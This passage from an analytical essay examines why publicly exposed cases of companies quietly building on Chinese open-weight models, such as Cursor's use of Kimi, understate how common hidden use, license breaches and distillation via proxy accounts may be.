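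Few customers have this much power, and the dispute would probably have happened even if nobody had asked about the operation. Still, sensitive customers might accept an inspector they trust more than the supplier. Here, an independent official inside the government could have read the risk scores and reported only apparent breaches of the two restrictions.

### What exposed cases leave out

Fynn found Kimi because Cursor left the model's name in an identifier and forgot to block a simple test. Developers could read the configuration file of Rakuten's model because Rakuten had published it. A company that renamed the model and kept its files private would probably not have become a reported case, so the known cases can't show how common hidden use is. Two exposures could result from 10 hidden uses if each had a 20% chance of exposure, or from 2,000 if each had a 0.1% chance.

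The number of companies that use Chinese models doesn't settle this either. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* suggests that most American AI startups use Chinese open-weight models somewhere in their products. If so, Cursor was unusual mainly because its use of one was noticed. But Sequoia is an investor describing an impression, and it doesn't estimate how many of these startups disclose the models or have a duty to.

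Breaches that are easy to cure are also more likely to be exposed, because a company that would lose its model has much more reason to hide a breach than one that forgot a notice. Suppose there are 100 hidden breaches, half of them curable, and outsiders expose 20% of the curable ones and 2% of the others. The public would learn of ten curable breaches and one incurable breach, and might conclude that incurable breaches are rare.

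The speed of discovery is misleading for a similar reason. Outsiders identified both base models within about a day, but a model that has stayed hidden for two years would not be among the reported cases. Moonshot AI's friendly response also doesn't show that licensors are usually lenient, because a licensor that demands money or ends a license has no need to announce it, and the licensee would rather keep it private.

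The evidence on distillation has two gaps. Reuters found its examples in documents that researchers and companies had published, so the examples overrepresent people who saw no need for secrecy. The accusations about proxy accounts come from hosts that noticed something suspicious, so they omit any campaign that the hosts mistook for ordinary customer activity.
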